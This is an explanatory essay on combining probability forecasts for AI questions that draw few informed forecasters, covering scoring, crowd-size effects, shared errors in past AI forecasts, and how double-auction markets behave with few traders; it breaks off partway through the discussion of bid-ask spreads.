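# Combining forecasts on AI questions when few informed people take part

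## What is being compared, and why do many AI questions have few forecasters?

Forecast aggregation means turning several people's beliefs about an uncertain event into one probability. Organisers usually do this with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, or with a poll, where people state probabilities and a formula combines them. Familiar topics such as elections and sport attract thousands of forecasters, but many questions about artificial intelligence attract far fewer.

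An example is *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. To forecast the year's best figure, someone has to know how METR chooses and times its tasks, which models it will get to test before the year ends, and how unreliable its estimates become once a model can do nearly everything in the test set. Few people outside METR and the AI companies know much of that. The market had about 30 traders when its price implied a 53% chance of a horizon above 20 hours.

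### Forecasts, scores and resolution

That 53% is a probability forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they give. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. Someone who knows only that a third of such questions end in "yes" can be perfectly calibrated by answering 33% to all of them.

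The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Now suppose the 70% is exactly right. The forecaster should then expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 for knowing nothing. So an average Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecasters, and comparing two mechanisms means little unless they were used on similar questions. The staff of Metaculus, a site where people state probabilities without betting, made this point about their own record. The site's Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of users' forecasts,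 scored 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, and a critic had described its performance as near chance. The staff simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same questions and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Nobody can score a forecast until someone resolves the question by declaring the outcome under rules written beforehand. These rules can be detailed. Kalshi, a US exchange for real-money event contracts, has a contract called *TOPMODEL* on which language model will top Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. Polymarket, a real-money market that runs on a blockchain, instead has a contract on which company is on top at noon. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket while every model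 that Kalshi had listed settled as "no", according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). An organiser can also annul a question, in which case forecasts on it are not scored.

### The four mechanisms and the three tests

A double auction is a market in which traders post offers to buy and sell a contract, and a trade happens only when a buy offer matches a sell offer. Kalshi and Polymarket work this way. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and last traded at 53 cents, people read that price as a 53% probability of the event.

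A logarithmic market maker is a program that always quotes a price, so a lone trader can buy or sell without waiting for another trader. The economist Robin Hanson devised its pricing rule, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which also caps the sponsor's loss in advance.

In a scoring-rule poll, people state probabilities and a formula combines their answers. The organiser pays or ranks them by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which they expect to do best by reporting what they truly believe.

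An extremized average is one such formula. It averages the forecasts and then moves the result away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number above 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%.

Extremizing, the last mechanism, can be combined with the others, because the two markets and the poll collect beliefs, whereas extremizing adjusts beliefs that someone has already collected. An organiser can run a poll and then extremize the answers. Metaculus did something close to this. It computed both the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction from the same users' forecasts, but the Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records and then extremized. On the 64 yes-or-no AI questions, the Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction, at 0.182 against 0.207. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, it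 did slightly worse, at 0.103 against 0.096 on a comparable scale.

Anyone choosing among these mechanisms needs to compare their accuracy, their manipulability, and the money and time they require. The Brier score, or a similar measure, evaluates accuracy by comparing forecasts with what happened. Manipulability is how far one person with a motive can shift the published probability, and how much they must spend to do it. The money includes any subsidy a sponsor provides so that informed people gain by revealing what they know, and the time includes the hours forecasters and question-writers spend.

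### How many people take part?

A question is thin when it has few active informed participants, roughly fewer than 30 and often fewer than 10. Public counts of participants don't measure how much those people know, but they are a starting point.

Metaculus shows a forecaster count beside each question. On its list of AI questions in June 2026, the counts ranged from 3 to about 1,900, with a median of 55. On another 2026 Metaculus list, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do), the median for AI questions was 91. Together the lists hold 43 different AI questions, and more than a quarter had fewer than 30 forecasters. Neither list is a random sample. The counts probably include people who forecast once and never came back, so the number of active forecasters is lower.

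| Question on Metaculus (shortened) | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| When will the first general AI system be announced? | about 1,900 |
| What will be the highest score on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark before 2027? | 755 |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | 168 |
| Will the US require cybersecurity around AI models before 2030? | 59 |
| Will smugglers take controlled AI chips into China through certain countries before 2026? | 38 |
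| How many top AI labs will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines in 2034? | 18 |
| Five years after AGI, what will be the death rate from infectious disease? | 14 |
| Will the top two AI labs' yearly revenue rate pass $1 trillion in 2030? | 9 |
| Will any of certain AI companies be nationalized before 2030? | 3 |

The pattern seems to come from how narrow the questions are. Difficulty doesn't explain it, since the date of the first general AI is about as hard to forecast as anything in the table, and some 1,900 people have forecast it. Eleven of the questions ask about the world five years after AGI. Within that series, 168 people made forecasts about human extinction, 85 about whether anyone would have uploaded a human mind, and 14 about deaths from infectious disease. Even two questions on nearly the same subject can differ forty-fold. The ARC-AGI-2 question had 755 forecasters,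 while Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), on the older version of that benchmark, had 19, though that count may date from soon after the question opened.

Policy questions have more forecasters than their specialised wording would suggest. Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, about a legal cap on computing power, had 43 forecasters, and the site listed related questions with 59 to 145. Adding a condition lowers the number. Twelve people forecast on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, a pair of questions about when AIs will be able to develop AI software, one assuming such restrictions and the other assuming none. Metaculus annulled the first because the restrictions never came.

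Manifold's specialised questions fall in the same range. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had 63 traders. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* had 23; it asks whether Washington will repeat an order that cut off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. (The figures come from unlabelled page headers that appear to count traders.)

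For real-money venues, trading volumes are easier to find than trader counts, and the headline AI question there attracts a lot of money. DeFi Rate reports that Polymarket traders exchanged $36.3 million on the "best AI model" contract for December 2025 and $4.2 million on the October 2026 contract. Trading on Kalshi's October version totalled about $97,000. Specialised questions are mostly absent. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) counted 3,969 science and technology markets in a sample of roughly a million, nearly half of which were on sport.

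Platform-wide figures suggest how many people trade in less prominent markets, though none of them isolates AI. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) covers 764,378 Polymarket events, and its data imply an average of about 335 wallets per event. But 1% of events took 64% of the volume, so the typical event probably has far fewer. On Kalshi, the median politics market had 127 trades, the highest median of any subject in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), but a dozen people could easily make that many. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examines who supplies the standing offers in 600 Polymarket markets. The median market had the equivalent of 32 equally active suppliers, but one to three wallets dominated some thin or niche markets.

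### Few people, few informed people, little money

A small minority of traders may set the price in a market with thousands of users. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted the users of Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded. The 70% who made ten trades or fewer produced 2% of the dollar volume. The 0.2% who made more than 5,000 trades produced 78.7% of it and earned a return of 1.5%, while people who traded once lost 56% of what they put in. Profit is only a rough sign of knowledge, since a fast algorithm can make money without any view on who will win. Still, the trades that moved prices most came from traders whose positions proved the most accurate on average.

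Qin and Yang, however, found that Polymarket markets with a wider spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, had lower forecast errors. A wide spread normally means few people are trading. They suggest that niche markets attract specialists, while amateurs whose trades add noise go elsewhere. That may be right, but they measured error with the Brier score, which also falls when questions are easy, and niche markets may include more questions with near-certain outcomes. At the least, the finding is a reason not to assume that a market with little trading is inaccurate.

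A market can also have too little money in it, which is a separate problem from having few informed forecasters. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, reported that patchy trading in contracts on financial events gave orders an outsize effect on the price. A sponsor can fix that kind of thin trading with a subsidy. The subsidy may also attract some of the people who already know how METR times its tasks, but it cannot increase the number of people who know this.

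### Why informed people stay away

Often, few people are well informed about the subject of an AI question. A comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* pointed traders to a rough poll of METR's own staff, who are about as well placed as anyone to answer. People who forecast in public are usually less well placed. *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* argues against listing the site's numbers among expert forecasts, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents to a survey on AI progress as mostly junior.

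Experts are also busy, and the profit from trading may be too small to attract them, though good data on this are lacking. Suppose a researcher thinks a contract selling for 50 cents is worth 60. If she spends $100 on 200 contracts, her expected profit is $20, less fees and whatever she loses by pushing up the price as she buys. That is low pay if reading the rules and forming a view takes an afternoon.

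Some of the best-informed people are not allowed to trade on what they know. OpenAI forbids staff to bet on confidential information and fired a worker who did, as Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported. Gaskin (2026) notes that the rule is not a general ban on trading. Apple has since restricted its employees and contractors too, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Such policies were still unusual in March 2026, when Semafor asked more than 100 companies and found that few had explicit rules. The venues' own terms may matter more. The rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* exclude the leaderboard's employees and anyone with material non-public information, which rules out many of the experts on a question about unreleased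 models. Rules against trading for gain may be less of an obstacle to unpaid polls, and METR's staff did answer one.

Distant dates discourage people from staking money on a forecast. At an interest rate of 5%, a contract certain to pay $1 in eight years is worth about 68 cents today, so a trader has no reason to push its price higher unless the venue pays interest on the stake. Distant dates discourage people much less when they don't have to stake anything. For example, 1,900 people have forecast when general AI will arrive.

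The wording of a question can also make AI expertise less useful. The METR question on Manifold may resolve as "N/A" if METR stops publishing a headline figure and changes its tests too much for comparison, in which case an expert who correctly foresaw the change would earn nothing from it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* resolves "yes" only if the controls explicitly target frontier AI model development and take effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026. Forecasters have to predict both what the government will do and whether whoever resolves the question will think it counts, and expertise in AI helps with only part of that.

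## How much accuracy is lost when few people forecast?

Averaging makes forecasts more accurate because people's mistakes partly cancel. If one forecast is too high and another too low, their average is closer to the truth than at least one of them. When seven people answer a question instead of seventy, less of the error cancels. The loss in accuracy is smaller when people make similar mistakes, because a mistake that everyone makes stays in the average however many people answer.

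### What averaging removes

Let p* be the probability that someone would give if they knew everything the forecasters collectively know. Each person's error is their forecast minus p*. Suppose that errors average zero over many questions, that each person's error has the same variance s² (the average squared error), and that any two people's errors have correlation r. When r is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same error every time.

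The error of an average of n forecasts is the sum of the n errors divided by n. To get the variance of the sum, add up the n variances, each s², and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people, each rs². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so:

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The part with n in it shrinks as more people join. The other part, rs², is the shared error, and it stays the same size whether five people forecast or five thousand. In units of s², the variance comes to:

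| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When r is 0.4, the first five forecasters reduce the variance from 1.00 to 0.52, and the next 45 reduce it only to 0.41. Whatever r is, five people provide 80% of the reduction possible from averaging, and ten provide 90%.

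Lowering r can therefore reduce the variance more than raising n. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 get a variance of 0.36, which is lower than any number of people can reach when the correlation is 0.4. An organiser who can find only a handful of forecasters should care a lot about whether they all rely on the same sources.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, and adding weak forecasters can make an average worse. In a contest between forecasting bots and professional human forecasters on Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots did much worse (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

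We have assumed so far that the errors average out to zero over many questions. If they instead average b, a bias the forecasters share, the average squared error of the group's forecast is b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Bias and correlated error are easy to confuse because neither shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a misleading article leads every forecaster to overestimate a chip export bill's chances of passing, and a month later another article leads them all to underestimate a different bill's chances. Their errors are correlated but show no bias, because they go in opposite directions. If the forecasters consistently underestimate how fast AI will improve, they are biased. An organiser with enough past results can estimate a bias and adjust for it, as long as it persists. The organiser can't adjust for correlated error this way, because its direction on the next question is unknown.

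These variances add directly to the expected Brier score. If an event has true probability p*, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p*(1 − p*) + (p − p*)². The first term comes from chance, and the second is the squared error that the formula describes. Suppose r is 0.4 and individual forecasts typically miss by 20 percentage points, so s² is 0.04. Going from one forecaster to five then lowers the expected Brier score by 0.019, and going from five to fifty lowers it by another 0.004. Both gains are small compared with the 0.21 that chance contributes when p* is 70%.

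### Crowd size on Metaculus

Metaculus' records allow a rough check, because the Community Prediction can be scored a quarter of the way through the life of 626 yes-or-no questions with horizons of less than a year. Each doubling of the number of forecasters went with a Brier score about 0.012 lower (95% confidence interval from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher), so the data are barely compatible with no relationship. Questions with 2 to 7 forecasters scored 0.196 on average, those with 23 to 31 scored 0.174, and those with 91 to 127 scored 0.133. Only about 25 questions had fewer than 12 forecasters, so the figures for the smallest crowds are very noisy.

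This comparison is between different questions, and people choose which questions to answer. Popular questions seem to be easier, largely because more of them have a nearly certain answer, which would make large crowds look better. But the people who answer obscure questions are often the site's most committed users, who tend to be good forecasters, so the small crowds in this comparison may be more accurate than small crowds in general.

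The formula suggests that question choice, or chance, accounts for a good deal of the slope. At 0.012 per doubling, fifty forecasters should score 0.04 better than five. Even if errors were independent, averaging could produce a gain that big only if individual forecasts typically missed p* by about 47 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

Following the same questions as their crowds grow holds difficulty constant. On 163 questions that eventually drew 32 to 90 forecasters, the Community Prediction scored 0.236 when two people had answered, 0.197 when eight had, and 0.179 when 32 had. But later forecasters may know things that nobody knew when the question opened.

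The spread of the forecasts roughly indicates how much of that improvement came from averaging. The middle half of the forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points, whether 8, 16 or 32 people had answered. If the forecasts roughly follow a bell curve, their variance is about 0.024. Disagreement between people on the same question measures s²(1 − r), the part of the variance that averaging can reduce. Averaging two forecasts would leave about 0.012 of it, averaging eight would leave 0.003, and averaging 32 would leave less than 0.001. On these figures, averaging accounts for roughly 0.011 of the 0.057 improvement between two forecasters and 32. The true share may be higher, because some questions divide people much more than others, but news probably explains most of the improvement.

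The steady spread is also evidence against the common worry that later forecasters on Metaculus copy the median they see. If a growing share of them did, the spread would narrow.

Resampling avoids the problem of question choice more thoroughly. It starts with a question that at least 150people answered in the first quarter of its life. Each trial draws five of those people at random, calculates what the Community Prediction would have been with only those five, and scores it. This is repeated 5,000 times, then the same is done for ten people, twenty, fifty and so on. On Metaculus questions, average scores kept improving as the samples grew, but each added person helped less. The variation in scores between draws fell steeply at first and had mostly levelled off by about 30 people.

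Chance differences in who takes part add variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of forecasters. This fraction falls from 0.20 with five people to 0.03 with 30, and adding more people reduces it only slightly further, so 30 is probably not a special threshold.

Timing also affects this method, because the Community Prediction gives recent forecasts extra weight, and a draw of five people may miss all of the newest ones while a draw of fifty will nearly always include some. The resampled gains from adding forecasters are therefore probably somewhat too large. The method also only works on questions with big crowds. Five random members of a crowd of 150 may be quite unlike the only five people who forecast how many AI labs mention animal welfare in their guidelines, and those five could be more or less accurate.

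My best reading of these imperfect tests would put most of the benefit of numbers within the first ten or so people.

A forecast from ten people can still be unstable. As crowds on Metaculus grew from 8 people to 16, the Community Prediction moved by an average of 7 percentage points, and it moved by about the same amount between 16 and 32.

### Mistakes that large groups made about AI

To find errors that small and large groups share, one has to compare the large groups' forecasts with what happened, because comparing the groups with each other can't reveal those errors.

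According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate. Others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

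The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, on those 38 questions, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of individual accuracy. That is roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. The choice of group mattered much less, as the most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate.

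On AI the groups were wrong together. Four of the questions were about scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than most participants expected on all four:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
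|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

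The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So they did not underestimate the pace of all technology. Across the whole tournament, their errors look correlated but run in different directions in different fields, although someone who looked only at the AI questions would see a bias.

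Even the median forecasts were no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute says simple algorithms did well partly because little changed on many of the questions.

A larger group did better on AI benchmarks three years later. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

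| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

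The revenue forecast is the clearest case where having many forecasters didn't help. More than 300 people answered that question, so chance in who took part can have had little effect on the result, yet the median was barely half the true figure. Part of the reason may be that everyone saw the same starting figure. The survey form gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a months-old figure for OpenAI, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents explained that they had doubled or tripled the figure they were given. Epoch AI points out that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains some of the miss, and the rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

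Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 58% of the ranges for revenue and 87% for RE-Bench. When members of a group reason alike, they tend to be right or wrong together, so the group can easily do well on one question and badly on the next.

News can also shift a whole group's forecasts at once. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

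Shared error is harder to detect in the Metaculus record on AI, because a Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The record does show that large crowds have trouble with these questions. The Community Prediction only modestly beat a constant 50% on the 64 yes-or-no questions, which drew 10,497 forecasts, or about 164 each. It did better on the 88 questions about dates and quantities, scoring 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Metaculus staff said it had been too confident on the worst of those 88 questions.

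### The LEAP panel and the Millennium Prize

The Forecasting Research Institute built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to get regular forecasts from experts who seldom use forecasting sites. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute drew up lists of much-cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Fewer than one in ten of those listed took part, but that still provided 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Participants answer a new survey every month, and their pay depends partly on accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

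The 339 experts disagreed a great deal. Differences between them made up 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and the uncertainty that each expressed about their own estimate made up the other 49%. Averaging reduces the first part. Neither part includes error that the experts share. If they all start from the same false assumption, they can disagree about everything else and their forecasts can still all be too low.

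Recruiting forecasters from different backgrounds may do less to prevent this than one would hope. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar median forecasts, with few statistically significant differences between the groups. Recruiting two people from each group may therefore not give a much lower r than recruiting eight economists.

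In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had an accepted solution at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

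Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had published an AI solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

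Other groups had expected a longer wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year. One of the less pessimistic forecasts came from just 17 people, whose median on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. The questions differ in wording and perhaps in date, so this doesn't prove that the 17 were better forecasters, but the researchers' median was further off even though about a thousand more people contributed to it.

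The rules of LEAP's question make it less clear that its experts were badly wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a solution only counts once the Clay Institute recognises it. That requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from November 2026 can't meet those conditions before late 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve "no", and the experts' 10% will have been too high. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, had noticed the rule and gave 2%. The 2030 question could go either way, since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

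Even without that complication, one surprise doesn't show that a 20% forecast was wrong. If one forecaster said 20% and another said 40%, the event doubles the odds that the second was closer to the truth, which is useful but weak evidence. People also remember the low forecasts that failed more than the ones that held. For example, the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025 in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The median forecast from 73 people was 1%, and no AI system solved one by then.

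A better test would look at many of LEAP's forecasts together, but the institute does not seem to have published a full scoring yet. In October 2026, Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with results, and nearly all of those on AI's abilities and revenue were too low. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

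Forecasts made much closer to the date had the same problem. In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, on METR's measure. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Ajeya Cotra had a good record, having come third in the AI Digest survey, but by March she found her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

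Todd's comparison, however, is slanted toward finding underestimates, because it scores forecasts early. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year can already be too low, if AI has passed it, but nobody can yet tell whether it is too high. Todd also reports that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

People who expected very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can handle in real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter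 than the scenario and some extrapolations of METR's data imply.

Shared error on AI questions is hard to correct with a simple adjustment because forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Raising every AI forecast, based on the 2022 tournament, would have improved the AI Digest survey's medians for revenue, Cybench and OSWorld. It would also have worsened the medians for SWE-Bench Verified, public concern and FrontierMath, the last of which was almost exactly right.

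## Does a double auction work with only a few traders?

A double auction with thousands of traders usually has somebody willing to take the other side of a bet, but one with five can go for days without a trade. By then, the displayed price may be one that nobody would accept.

### How an order book works

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company releases a certain model before July. Ana thinks this is 70% likely and posts a bid, an offer to buy, at 60 cents. Ben thinks it is 50% likely and sells to her, which he can do without already owning a contract. Ana puts up 60 cents, Ben puts up 40, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that selling "yes" at 60 cents on Kalshi and Polymarket is the same as buying "no" at 40. The last trade now implies a 60% chance of release before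 July.

The next day the company announces a delay, and a third trader, Chloe, joins. All three want an expected gain of at least 10 cents a contract, to cover fees, effort and the chance that the other trader knows something they don't.

| Trader | Belief after the news | Would buy at | Would sell at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45% | 35 cents | 55 cents |
| Ben | 40% | 30 cents | 50 cents |
| Chloe | 32% | 22 cents | 42 cents |

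The order book is the list of these offers. The best bid is Ana's 35 cents, the best ask (offer to sell) is Chloe's 42, and the spread between them is 7 cents. Ana and Chloe disagree by 13 percentage points, but neither will accept the other's price, so nobody trades. The last traded price stays at 60 cents, although even Ana now thinks the release is 45% likely.

This order book could give a probability of 60% from the last trade, 38.5% from the midpoint of the best quotes, or a range of 35% to 42%. Maresca notes that Kalshi uses the last trade and Polymarket the midpoint, so the two venues could show very different probabilities for identical order books.

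The midpoint is close to the three traders' average belief of 39%, but it depends on whose offers are still open. If Chloe withdraws hers, the best ask becomes Ben's 50 cents and the midpoint rises to 42.5%, though nobody has changed their mind. According to *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026), Polymarket's data feed fills in a missing ask as $1, which would put the midpoint at 67.5% if only Ana's bid remained. A book with no offers can appear as a midpoint of 50% with a spread of 90 cents or more, and anyone who collects AI forecasts automatically could mistake that for a real forecast of 50%.

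### Why informed people may refuse to trade

Double auctions have a good record in small groups. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments, in which a few traders who didn't know each other's values captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. But Smith gave buyers and sellers different values for the goods, so a trade could benefit both. A prediction contract pays the same to whoever holds it, so one trader's profit is the other's loss.

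Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under four premises, private information gives people no reason to trade:

1. Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
2. People have already made every trade that would benefit all its parties, given what they knew beforehand. Nobody still wants insurance, for example.
3. They agree on what new evidence would mean, although they may disagree about how likely the event is.
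4. When they agree to a trade, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose the traders then receive private information and find a trade they all want. Before receiving the information, they could have agreed to make that trade whenever such a situation arose, and all would have expected to gain. The second premise rules out any such gain, so people are at best indifferent to trading, and those who strictly dislike risk won't trade.

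An example of Milgrom and Stokey's shows how the reasoning works. Dan and Eva consider an even-money bet, with Dan backing outcome A and Eva backing B. There are five possible pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability of this evidence and A | Probability of this evidence and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Dan can tell only whether the evidence is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Eva can tell only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". The evidence is 3, so Dan sees "3 or 4" and Eva sees "2 or 3". Dan gives A a two-thirds chance and Eva gives B a two-thirds chance, so both want to bet.

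Now suppose each of them considers what the other's willingness to bet implies about the evidence. If the evidence were 5, Dan would know it and refuse. So if Eva saw "4 or 5" and Dan was still willing, the evidence would have to be 4, which favours A, and she would refuse. Dan can work this out, so when he sees "3 or 4" and Eva accepts, he can rule out 4. That leaves 3, where the outcomes are equally likely. Eva can reach the same conclusion by reasoning from the other end of the range. The bet then has an expected value of zero for both of them, and any dislike of risk is enough to stop it.

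People do trade, so some of the premises must fail in practice. Hedging violates the second premise. A chip distributor that would lose business under new export controls may pay slightly more than "yes" contracts are worth because they act as insurance. A new market also violates the second premise, because people with different opinions haven't yet had a chance to bet against each other. That could produce a burst of trading at the start and little afterwards.

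Overconfidence violates the third premise, since each trader rates their own evidence more highly than the other trader rates it. Some people enjoy betting enough to accept a small expected loss. A sponsor's subsidy is a more direct incentive, because it lets traders as a group take out more than they put in. Without a subsidy, trading on specialised AI questions probably depends mostly on overconfidence, since they attract few people who want insurance or entertainment.

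Milgrom and Stokey also showed that prices can move to reflect everyone's information without any trades, so the theorem doesn't imply that prices are uninformative. In an order book, prices can move this way only if people keep revising their quotes, and the price of the last trade won't show the change.

### Fear of insiders

Anyone who leaves an offer standing risks trading with someone better informed. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed that this risk alone creates a bid-ask spread, even if the person posting quotes is indifferent to risk and expects no profit.

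Suppose the person quoting prices thinks an event is 50% likely, and a fraction f of the people who come to trade already know the answer. They buy if it is "yes" and sell if it is "no". Everyone else buys or sells at random. The chance that the next person buys is f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2 if the answer is "yes", and (1 − f)/2 if it is "no". By Bayes' rule, a purchase raises the probability of "yes" to (1 + f)/2 and a sale lowers it to (1 − f)/2. To break even, the quoter has to set the ask and the bid at those two values, so the spread is f dollars.

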